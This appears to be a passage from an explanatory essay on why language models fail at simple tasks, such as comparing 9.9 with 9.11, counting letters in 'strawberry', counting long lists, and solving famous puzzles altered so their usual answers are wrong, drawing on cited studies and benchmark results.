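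Two of Sandoval's results are still informative if they hold up. In the first, the model compared five pairs of numbers in the failing layout. It got two pairs wrong (9.8 and 9.11, 10.9 and 10.11) and three right (8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, 3.4 and 3.25). The version rule gives the wrong decimal answer for all five, so the model was not applying it consistently. The usual token explanation does not easily account for this either, because 8.12 should split in the same way as 9.11. Strong associations with the number 9.11 would fit better, although they do not explain the failure on 10.11.

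In the other experiment, Sandoval copied internal activity from an attention step, which passes information between positions in the text. The activity came from a run with the layout that produced a correct answer and went into a run with the layout that produced a wrong one. The copying corrected the answer for 9.8 and 9.11, and copying in the opposite direction made a correct run fail. The layout apparently determined whether the model used an ability it already had. The same repair did not work for 10.9 and 10.11.

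Better-controlled studies have looked at related confusions. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the numbers' closeness in value and with their edit distance, which is how many characters someone would have to change, add or delete to turn one number into the other. By edit distance, 100 and 200 are close because they differ in only one digit.

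Closeness in value alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and edit distance alone for about 21%. The researchers then labelled the numbers "int", a programming term for whole numbers, or "str", the term for text. With "int" the figures moved to about 65% and 16%, and with "str" to 41% and 31%. The labels therefore shifted the balance between reading the numbers as quantities and reading them as text, but removed neither reading. The explanations chatbots gave for 9.11 were similarly mixed.

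The practical effect of this varied widely between models. Marjieh and colleagues asked which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration, for example 685 or 791 parts per million when the target was 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the number that looked more similar, such as 685, over the closer one in 37% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 0.02%. GPT-4o was also among the models that failed on 9.11, so a model can handle one pair of competing readings almost perfectly and still fail on another.

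A model can also give a wrong answer even when the correct comparison can be read from its internal activity. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven small open models on pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but when the notations differed they were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity picked the larger number more than 90% of the time. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks this information, though the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the models used it.

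### The reverse mistake

By mid-2025 newer models had largely stopped making the original error, but some made the opposite one and treated version numbers as decimals. In July 2025 Zhu, writing for 16x Eval, which sells a tool for testing models, tried two prompts. Every model tested answered 9.9 to "which is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11". When asked "which version is bigger", Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 9.9 and gave an explanation based on decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9.11, which is correct for versions, but its explanation also confused versions with decimals.

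Here the qualifier specified the less usual reading, and Gemini's answer did not reflect it. Zhu suspects that developers fixed the decimal question in a way that biased models towards mathematics. Gemini may instead have recalled the answer from its training data. After July 2024, many articles appeared online that print this pair of numbers and explain that 9.9 is bigger, so a model trained on them could give that answer regardless of the word "version". Two prompts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

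In the blog post *Which one is larger?*, dodo13114arch (2025) changed the numbers to 3.11 and 3.9 because the original question was famous. The blogger recorded one result for each of ten combinations of model and settings, and only three counted as successes. GPT-5 failed with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. With the mode on, it explained that the numbers could be decimals or versions, such as Python versions, and asked which the user meant. The blogger then concluded that the question was badly designed. The new pair also strengthens the version-number reading, because 3.9 and 3.11 are well-known versions of Python. Ambiguity causes similar trouble for tests that add a supposedly irrelevant clause to a problem.

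In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, an informal poll of four models from 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered correctly that 9.11 is not bigger, and explained why by rewriting 9.9 as 9.90. In another Opper poll, which included older models, Mistral Small answered 9.11 even though its explanation correctly gave 9.9 as the larger number. Each poll asked a single question whose answer had long been widely available online, so even the correct answers may come partly from recall.

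Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a broader set of number tasks, including comparisons of increasingly long decimals. Claude stayed at least 90% accurate up to much greater lengths than the other two. These comparisons measure how well a model compares decimals, but not whether a change of wording changes how it reads the numbers.

A test of the reading would use new pairs on which the two rules disagree, and ask about each pair many times in separate conversations, both "as decimals" and "as software versions". A model that relied on a stored answer, or always preferred one reading, could get only one of the two questions right. A model that reliably answers both correctly must be using the qualifier to choose between two orderings. The chatbots of July 2024 met at most half of this standard. Their corrected answers suggest that they could compare decimals but had used the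 wrong reading, which is a different fault from reciting a memorised answer.

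## Do models count, or recall a count?

"Strawberry" contains three r's, and a wrong count can't be blamed on an ambiguous question, as a wrong answer about 9.11 could. In 2024, leading chatbots answered two. Most now get it right, but some of these have failed on "blueberry" or "cranberry", which suggests that they learned the answer to one famous question. Models do count when the material is very unlikely to have been memorised, such as long runs of a single letter, but only up to a limit, which ranges from a handful of items to about 600.

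### Letters inside tokens

GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as the three tokens "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024). Each token reaches the model as a number, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token has two r's. The model can only have learned this from text that shows how words are spelled. To answer without intermediate steps, it has to know how many r's each token contains and add them up (0 + 1 + 2 = 3).

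The tokens that make up a word also change with capitals, spaces and punctuation. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists sixteen ways of writing "strawberry" that involve 22 different tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary. A model has to learn that all sixteen spell the same word.

Counting the r's in "strawberry" is much easier for a model if it spells the word out first. Once it has written "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter is usually a separate token, and the model can write a running total next to every r. At each step, it only has to recognise one letter and add one if that letter is an r.

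Rabe and colleagues trained small models from scratch and, in some of them, mixed information about each token's letters into the numbers that represent it. In the largest pair, with fewer than a billion parameters each, this raised accuracy at counting a given letter in a word from 12.6% to 27.4%. The modified model gave the correct count of three r's in "strawberry", while the ordinary model gave two. Lack of direct access to letters is therefore part of the problem, but the modified model still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong.

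Neither model could spell any of the test words backwards. Both kept giving the ordinary spelling, such as "wheat" instead of "taehw". GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it switched from reverse to ordinary alphabetical order.

### Common words are no easier

Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, asked GPT-4o for the number of r's in each of 7,790 English words. It got 1,188 of them wrong, or 15.25%. It was slightly better at counting a's (13.0% wrong) and m's (11.8%).

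One simple explanation would be that GPT-4o had stored letter counts for some words and not others. If so, it should do best on common words, which it had the most opportunity to learn. Fu and colleagues tested this with eight models and 10,000 randomly chosen words. They asked for the count of every letter in a word, and marked the word wrong if any count was wrong. The prompt included the correct counts for "strawberry" as a worked example. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half.

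That is close to the error rate Conde and colleagues found for r alone, although getting every letter right is a much stricter requirement. The word lists differ, so the comparison is rough. The rates may be close because the required answer made the model list the letters one by one, which partly spells out the word.

Fu and colleagues then compared the errors with several features of the words. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation among the eight models. A positive correlation means words with more of the feature had more errors, and a correlation near zero means no relationship.

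| Feature of the word | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Repeated letters (all letters minus different letters) | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Word frequency made practically no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models look up a stored count for each word. The result fits the prediction of McCoy and colleagues that familiar inputs matter less than familiar tasks and answers. In this task, the word is the input and the count is the answer.

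Repeated letters had the largest effect on errors. The models could usually tell which letters a word contained, since they rarely reported absent ones, but they often made mistakes when a letter occurred more than once. When a letter occurred twice, the error rate was similar whether both copies were in the same token or in different ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that tokenisation is not the main cause of the errors.

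When a letter occurred two or three times, most of the wrong counts were too low, possibly because adding up is harder than noticing a single letter. Fu and colleagues also suggest that models lean towards 0 and 1 because most letters occur once or not at all in a word, so training text mostly shows these counts. That would be another case of the pull towards common answers. Some smaller models seem to do little more than give a common answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several small open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and that the Gemma and Qwen models among them answered "1" to nearly everything.

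These results do not show whether a model has stored the answer to "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" The word is fairly ordinary, but this question about it is far more common than the same question about almost any other word.

### Three explanations under test

In 2024 people commonly blamed miscounting on tokenisation, a lack of letter-level training text, or words with too many different letters for the model to keep apart. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested all three explanations with questions about 500 words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time when asked how often a letter occurs in a word, and eight open models were right between 27% and 61% of the time.

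To test the first explanation, Xu and Ma put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. They also forced the software to pass the word to the model as single-letter tokens. If tokens were the obstacle, accuracy should have risen, but it mostly stayed level or fell. Xu and Ma regard the token explanation as refuted, which goes a little too far. Splitting the word removes one difficulty but adds another, because a model trained on larger pieces has little practice with words in this form. Rabe and colleagues' models, which had the spelling from the start of training, did improve.

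To test the second explanation, they asked the models to judge whether film reviews and tweets were positive or negative, or which emotion they expressed, with the text written out as separate letters. Accuracy fell only slightly compared with normal text, so the models could read letter by letter. But recognising a word from its letters does not involve counting, so a model could do it well and still be unpractised at counting.

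The retraining experiments suggest that training on counting matters. Conde and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o to count the r's in a separate set of words. Its error rate for r's on the 7,790 test words fell from 15.25% to 0.74%. The error rate for m's also fell, from 11.8% to 1.6%, although the model had been trained only on r's. The error rate for a's hardly changed. Conde and colleagues think the model learned how many r's each token contains. If so, it would recall the count for each token but still have to add the counts for each new word. This cannot fully explain the results, because learning the number of r's in each token would not help the model count m's.

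Xu and Ma obtained a narrower improvement with Llama 3. Training it to count a given letter roughly doubled its accuracy on that task, from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting all the letters in a word fell from 74.6% to 64.4%, and at counting the different letters from 57.8% to 35.0%. Training on one kind of letter counting evidently does not always help with other kinds.

The third explanation failed more clearly. Accuracy showed no consistent trend when Xu and Ma varied the number of different letters in words of the same length, but it dropped as words grew beyond ten letters.

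Asking the model to reason before answering helped most, bringing GPT-4o close to 100%. Separating the letters in the question made little difference. Models specialised in programming also solved the tasks when asked to write a short Python program, but failed when asked directly. The models' main weakness was therefore in producing a total without writing down the steps.

### Strawberry, blueberry and cranberry

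By August 2025 the strawberry question no longer separated good models from bad ones. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, a blogger asked ten models 100 times each how many r's are in "strawberry", with no further instructions. Nine were right every time. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose wrong answers included two and four.

The blogger then asked 274 times how many b's are in "blueberry". Most models again had a perfect score, but GPT-5 Chat often answered three instead of two. In one reply it supported this by spelling the word "blueberrby". Many of its correct replies also began with three, and it corrected itself only after going through the letters.

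GPT-5's router, which decides whether a question goes to a reasoning model, cannot explain these errors, because the blogger sent the questions straight to GPT-5 Chat. Some users had blamed the router for similar failures, and OpenAI's chief executive said that it had been broken at the time. Tokenisation is not a good explanation either, because one user had written "blueberry" in several ways, including some that split it into single letters, and GPT-5 still found three b's every time.

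Three is the answer to the strawberry question. A model that had learned to answer "three" after seeing "how many times does the letter" and the name of a berry would make this mistake. Answer recall is plausible here but not proven, because other models made different mistakes. For example, OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, sometimes answered "one".

OpenAI later announced on X that ChatGPT could "at long last" answer the strawberry question. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many 'R's are in 'strawberry'* confirms this, but also reports that people replying to the post found other failures. ChatGPT repeatedly said that "cranberry" had one r.

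| Question | Correct answer | Reported wrong answer | Result of always answering "three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| r's in "strawberry" | 3 | 2 (chatbots in 2024) | Right |
| b's in "blueberry" | 2 | 3 (GPT-5 Chat, 2025) | Wrong |
| r's in "cranberry" | 3 | 1 (ChatGPT, after OpenAI's announcement) | Right |

GPT-5 Chat's blueberry error may have come from carrying over the strawberry answer to a question where that answer was wrong. The same answer would have been right for "cranberry", but ChatGPT did not give it, so whatever had improved its answer on "strawberry" seems to have been tied to that word.

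Many people suspect that developers trained their models on the question directly. 9to5Google mentions a suspicion that OpenAI hardcoded the answer but reports no confirmation. Rabe and colleagues present screenshots from 7 January 2026 as evidence of explicit training. But screenshots show only what a model answered, and the model could have picked up the answer through ordinary training on web pages about the famous question, as with 9.11 and 9.9.

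Direct training remains an inference, but the failure on "cranberry" is evidence against a fix that trained the general skill of counting letters. When Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o to count r's in many different words, it made almost no errors on new ones. Training that thorough would probably have corrected "cranberry" as well.

Rabe and colleagues also collected screenshots from 16 November 2025 of models failing on altered words. By then the leading models answered the standard question correctly, but misspelling "strawberry" with an extra r and adding a distracting remark in brackets made Gemini fail. Other examples use further misspellings and a made-up word. These were the successes among a few attempts to make the models fail, so they show that such failures were easy to find but not how frequent they were.

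Adding an r to "strawberry" changes the correct answer to four, so a model that recalls "three" will fail. A model that silently corrects the spelling, just as GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own" when decoding, will also fail. A made-up word has no famous answer to recall and no usual spelling to restore, so a wrong count is more likely to come from miscounting than from recall. A long series of correct counts on such words would be good evidence that the model can count letters.

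### New lists of words

Counting the items in random lists avoids both hidden letters and stored answers. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for a single number in reply. On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

Some lists contained random strings of letters and digits instead of words. The longest of these took up about four times as many tokens per item as the equivalent lists of common words. All seven models did better on these lists than on the common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though more tokens might be expected to make counting harder. Ait Hou and colleagues note that random strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped. The models did not need familiar items to count them,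 which agrees with what Fu and colleagues found for letters.

The wrong answers differed from model to model. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every list of ten but on only 5% of lists of eleven. Its most frequent wrong answer was 12, which is presumably more common in text than 11, so the bias towards common numbers may have contributed. But that bias can't explain the errors of all the models. OLMo's most frequent wrong answers were 11, 8 and 9, and nearly all of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were too low.

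None of these errors can come from a stored answer to the particular list, but they may still come from a tendency to give certain numbers. The right answer could usually be recovered from the models' internal activity even when they gave a wrong one, as in the number comparisons of Yuchi and colleagues.

### How far a model can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models on the simplest possible list, one item repeated. They gave the models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many a's there were, starting with one item and adding one at a time. The models could not use tools such as calculators or program code, and only the exact number was accepted.

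They then looked for the length at which each model stopped being reliable. For every possible cut-off τ, they worked out the share of exact answers up to that length, *p*₁, and beyond it, *p*₂. The model's counting capacity is the cut-off that fits its record best, subject to

$$p_1 > \tfrac{1}{2} > p_2$$

A model is right more often than not up to its capacity and usually wrong beyond it. An isolated mistake at a short length does not lower the measured capacity.

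Guessing cannot produce a high capacity. Suppose that a model has only a rough idea of the length and picks at random from four numbers around the right one. Its chance of being right each time is *q* = ¼. The chance that it is right at more than half of *k* different lengths is at most

$$\left(2\sqrt{q(1-q)}\right)^k \approx 0.866^k$$

For 49 lengths this is less than one in a thousand, so a capacity of about 50 is strong evidence that the model uses more than the apparent length of the text.

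The median capacity was 50, and the highest was 627, from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on. Accuracy typically stayed near 100% and then collapsed over a range equal to about a tenth of the capacity. The table shows some results for models that can run with or without reasoning.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
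| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |

Among other recent models, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Grok 4.6 reached 226. Two runs of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small gaps between models mean little. But newer models are clearly not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 counted to about 620, while its successor, Opus 4.7, counted to less than 160. The median still rose, from 27 for models released in 2024 to 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Dai and Fan's catalogue ends with models from around August 2026, so these figures don't cover the strongest systems of December.

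Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. GPT-4o, by contrast, counted letters almost perfectly when it reasoned first. Dai and Fan explain the difference by arguing that written notes help only if the model can tell which item each note belongs to. The letters of "strawberry" differ and come in a known order, so the model can attach a running total to each one. In a row of 300 identical a's, a note reading "150 so far" does not show where to continue.

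A model could get round this by copying the sequence and numbering the items as it goes. But when Dai and Fan asked two models to reproduce the sequence exactly, the models managed it only up to a few hundred items.

Changing the symbol between the items is an inert edit, because the number of a's stays the same, but it can still have a large effect. With section signs (§) instead of commas, the capacity of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning fell from 370 to 42, and that of Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning fell from 89 to 19. Gemini 3.7 Flash barely changed, from 351 to 349. Across sixteen models and eleven ways of writing the sequence, the number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within a model. The models still ranked in roughly the same order across formats, so the test measures something about the model as well as the format.

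The drop may occur because models have learned to count in formats that are common in training text, and the skill carries over only partly to rare ones. Memorisation in a stricter sense is also conceivable because, unlike with random lists, there is only one sequence of each length for a given symbol and separator. A developer could train a model on every sequence up to length 600. Nothing suggests that anyone has, and the test is easy to repeat with new symbols.

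The first version of the study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, appeared in May 2026 and covered 126 model variants. It compared the models' method to counting on fingers, which works until the fingers run out, and concluded that the models only appear to follow a rule. A limit alone doesn't show this, because a person who loses count at 300 was still counting until then. The later version is more cautious, treating counting as a possible test of how well a model keeps track of a long task and leaving open whether the limit matters for practical work.

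### Errors of exactly ten or a hundred

Many of the wrong answers beyond the limit followed a pattern. In one run with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 of the 47 errors beyond the limit were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right in 49 of the 56 answers in that range, but the whole number was right in only nine. When Dai and Fan asked for the last digit alone, the model got it right in 233 of 240 tries with sequences of up to 479 items, compared with about one in ten expected from guessing.

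Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model with a capacity of about 75, made a similar error on a smaller scale. Its most common wrong answer was exactly ten too low, which also leaves the last digit correct. Such answers made up 11 of its 49 errors when it answered in digits.

A slip in writing the number could produce such errors, so Dai and Fan also asked for the answer in English words. Gemini still wrote "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, and was exactly 100 short in 31 of its 62 errors. Gemma was ten short in 14 of its 42 errors. The mistake must therefore happen before the model writes its final answer. Gemini reasons before it answers, and may lose the hundred there. Gemma answered immediately, so its missing ten cannot come from written steps.

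A model that recalled a number, or guessed one from the length of the text, would get the last digit right only by chance. These errors look more like a count that went wrong in one place. Other errors fit the earlier pattern of common answers. Well beyond their limits, many models gave the same round numbers regardless of the true count, most often 500 in the study's first version.

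## What happens when a famous puzzle is altered so that its usual answer is wrong?

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, the puzzle becomes simple counting, because Monday is three days after Friday.

A model that recalls the usual answer will get the altered puzzle wrong, even though the answer-changing edit makes it easier than the original. In studies from 2025 and 2026, most models scored between 20 and 65 percentage points lower on altered puzzles. Recall of the originals explains part of that loss, but models also fail on some easy questions that have no famous original.

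### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a plain reading gives the answer. In the version of the cowboy riddle they tested, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on either Sunday or Monday. In the original version of another riddle, six people each take one of six eggs, yet one egg stays in the basket because the last person takes the basket with the egg still in it. The altered version has only five people.

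The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. No model used extended reasoning, so the results show how models do when they answer more or less at once. On average, the models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. The researchers also tested 100 people, who each answered three items of each kind on paper with no time limit. The people did better on the altered versions (80.5%) than on the riddles (50.5%).

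These figures count any answer that logically works. When only the standard answer counted, people scored 36.7% and 77.4%, and the models' pattern also stayed the same. Individual models differed widely, as these results for six of the nine show (all in per cent):

| Model | Riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
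| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

The last column comes from a test of verbatim memorisation, in which each model was given the first 40% of a riddle and had to continue it. Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them. For individual riddles, the researchers compared how closely a model's continuation matched the real text with how often the model answered correctly. When the match was one standard deviation closer, the odds of solving the riddle (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.43 times as high, but the odds of solving its altered version were 0.76 times as high. With a match that much closer, a model's chance of solving an altered riddle would drop from 50% to about 43%.

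That effect is modest, but recall of the original riddles explains its direction. If some riddles were just easier to understand than others, models should do better on both versions of them. Instead, models did better on the original versions of some riddles and worse on the altered versions of the same riddles.

However, a model that has memorised a riddle does not always give the usual answer when the riddle is altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 did, yet it solved 86% of the altered ones. It looked for a trick in about 3% of its answers to the altered riddles, compared with about 78% for Claude.

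In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick when a plain reading was enough. This figure covers any inventive reading of the question, whether or not the model gave the original riddle's answer. It is therefore better evidence that the models recalled a template, the method riddles usually need, than that they recalled particular answers.

One defence of the models is that questions worded like riddles nearly always contain a trick, so it is sensible to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still did not check whether a given question required a trick answer. Some of the altered questions do sound as if they contain a trick. One describes a girl holding an open book and reading it, then asks how she is using it. But people answered such questions well, so the odd wording cannot fully explain the models' errors.

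The comparison with people has a different weakness. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorised answer to resist. Their scores show that the altered riddles are easy for people new to them. A person who has told the cowboy riddle for years might also answer "the horse" without noticing the change.

### Puzzles made trivial, then retold

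In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made a similar test by editing 97 well-known logic puzzles by hand until each had an obvious answer. They called the results "unpuzzles".

One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all of them end up the same colour? If a purple and a yellow one meet, the three counts change like this:

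$$(p,\; y,\; m) \to (p-1,\; y-1,\; m+2)$$

When a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, the difference between the purple and yellow counts stays the same, and the difference between each of them and the maroon count changes by 3. Other meetings work the same way, so the difference between any two counts can change only by a multiple of 3. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must also be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of 3, so the answer is no.

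The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can then pair off, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 correctly answered yes, but it reused the argument about remainders. It argued that a single colour was possible because the remainders no longer ruled it out, which doesn't follow. A right answer to an altered puzzle can therefore still come from template recall.

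The human graders looked for such leftovers in the solutions. They also counted the wrong solutions that were nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution, and the last column of this table shows that count as a share of each model's wrong answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Puzzles | Unpuzzles | Wrong answers that nearly copy the original's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 50 |
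| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 86.7 | 59.8 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 93.8 | 62.9 | 56 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 87.6 | 59.8 | Not counted |
| o3 (reasoning) | 87.6 | 74.2 | Not counted |

The graders could examine the solutions of eight models. About 45% of those models' wrong answers nearly copied the solution to the original puzzle, and about 82% contained at least some material from it, such as an assumption that no longer held. R1 and o3 often gave only a final answer, so the graders could not classify their solutions, but Malek and colleagues report that these two models' wrong answers usually matched the original puzzle's answer.

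The reasoning models did better than the other models on the unpuzzles, but still scored 13 to 31 points lower on them than on the original puzzles. When o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong, they copied the original more often than GPT-4o did. Stronger models presumably make fewer mistakes of other kinds, so recall causes a larger share of their errors.

The researchers then checked whether models could solve the same easy problems when they were worded differently. They had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic, and checked the results by hand. The chameleons became football fans, of whom 31 support Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third.

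All nine models in this test did better on the retold versions than on the unpuzzles, by 5 to 19 points. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and R1 from 67% to 73%. The strongest model, o3, rose from 75% to 80%, a difference of only three puzzles. It had scored 73% on the originals of these 64, so the edit had not lowered its score on this subset. The nine results are not fully independent, because all the models answered the same questions, but it would be odd for all nine to improve if resemblance to the original made no difference.

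### A drifting boat and other small edits

The largest losses come from RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Recitation over Reasoning*. It has 158 pairs of written problems, mostly at primary-school level, and 57 pairs with pictures. The people who altered the problems had to change as little text as possible while requiring a different solution method, and they were not allowed to change only the numbers.

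One problem asks how long a boat takes to return after travelling downstream for 8 hours, given a speed of 15 km/h in still water and a current of 3 km/h. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and comes back at 12 km/h, so the answer is 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat *drifts* downstream. It moves only as fast as the current and covers 24 km, so the return trip takes 2 hours. o1 still calculated 144 km and answered 12 hours.

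On average, models scored 52 points lower on the altered written problems. Reasoning models did little better than the rest. R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, o1 from 86.1% to 29.9% and o3-mini from 86.0% to 24.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 25.1% of the altered problems right with reasoning switched on and 26.8% with it off. Even with five tries at each altered problem, o1 found the right answer at least once for only 43% of them.

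Part of the gap exists because Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve. But this can't explain why scores on the altered questions were so low. The edits also seem easier to miss than those in the unpuzzles, since changing a single verb can make the usual method useless.

Of the 158 altered problems, 32 have no solution. One asks which way the smoke from an electric train blows. No model recognised more than 15% of these as unsolvable, and R1 recognised only 3%. Even without them, o1 would have solved only about 34% of the altered problems, so they are not the main reason for the low overall scores. Exercises in textbooks and on the web nearly always have a solution, so models may have learned to expect one. When the researchers told the models that the wording was correct and showed them another unsolvable problem as an example, GPT-4.5's score rose from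 13% to 58%, but R1's reached only 11%.

The picture problems were mostly altered questions about famous optical illusions. On these, GPT-4.5 dropped from 91% to 18% and o1 from 90% to 19%, while several weaker models dropped far less. The researchers read the answers and found that OpenAI's models were more likely to identify the famous illusion first. That helped with the original questions but seems to have led the models to overlook what the altered ones asked.

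RoR-Bench marks answers only as right or wrong, so its scores do not show how many wrong answers repeat the original's answer. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, looked more closely at how models went wrong. They wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that leading models, which were nearly perfect on the originals, did much worse on the variants. The reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The paper describes recalled solutions and needless elaboration as the dominant errors but does not count them.

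In the usual version of one riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room on fire, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. The lions' room is safe because they have starved to death. When a variant changed three years to three days, one model still chose the lions' room, with the incorrect explanation that after three days the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

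Some of the answers that the researchers marked wrong were reasonable. In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The accepted answer is that the dog is bald. The grading rules exclude a frozen river, which the weather makes unlikely, but other solutions are possible. Ambiguous items like this one lower the scores for reasons unrelated to recall.

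*Misguided Attention* (2025), a public collection listed on Ecosyste.ms, contains many more altered riddles and thought experiments, including a trolley problem in which the five people on the track are already dead. This collection, the unpuzzles and RoR-Bench are all online, so models may have been trained on them, and a high score is weaker evidence today than it was in 2025.

Recent models are good at unaltered puzzles, including little-known ones. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from a question-and-answer site for *Puzzling-Bench*, and GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of a set of 255. A high score on unaltered puzzles doesn't predict performance on altered versions. In the study by Fascendini and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost every unaltered riddle but only about a third of the altered ones.

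### From a wrong answer to recall

A wrong answer to an altered puzzle does not by itself show that the model recalled the original. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The altered puzzle is no harder than the original.
2. The model can solve the same problem in other words.
3. The model's wrong answers match the original's answer or solution.

When a model fails an altered puzzle, recall of the original is the most natural explanation if the new version is no harder, the model can solve similar problems in other wording, and its wrong answer is the original puzzle's answer. Recall would then explain both the failure and the particular wrong answer. If the new version is harder, the added difficulty may have caused the failure. If the model also fails similar problems in other wording, it may lack the skill. If it gives some other wrong answer, the edit may have confused it.

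The first premise has the most support. Fascendini and colleagues measured it, at least for people new to the riddles, and the unpuzzles are trivial by design. The premise is less certain for RoR-Bench, where an altered problem can need a less familiar method or have no solution.

Only Malek and colleagues tested the second premise directly, and their results support it only in part. GPT-4o got 67% of the 64 unpuzzles wrong and 48% of the retold versions wrong, so retelling the problems removed less than a third of its errors. For o1, the error rate fell from 50% to 41%, a reduction of less than a fifth.

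These reductions look small next to the share of errors that nearly copied the original, which was 40% for GPT-4o and 56% for o1 on the full set. One possible reason is that the models recalled the old solution to some unpuzzles they would have failed anyway. Another is that the retelling did not fully hide the original. Football fans who switch teams in pairs still resemble chameleons that change colour in pairs, and a model may connect the two. In that case, the retold versions understate the effect of recall.

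The clearest evidence on the third premise is the 45% of wrong answers that nearly copied the original puzzle's solution. The 90.8% from the riddles is larger but is weaker evidence of answer recall, because it also includes newly invented tricks. Even a matching answer can be a coincidence when only a few answers are possible. For example, a model that says "no" to the altered chameleon puzzle may be guessing, unless it also writes out the old proof.

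Fascendini and colleagues measured memorisation separately for each riddle and model. Mistakes were more common where memorisation was stronger, as we would expect if recall causes the errors. No single study combines this measurement with retold versions and a count of copied solutions.

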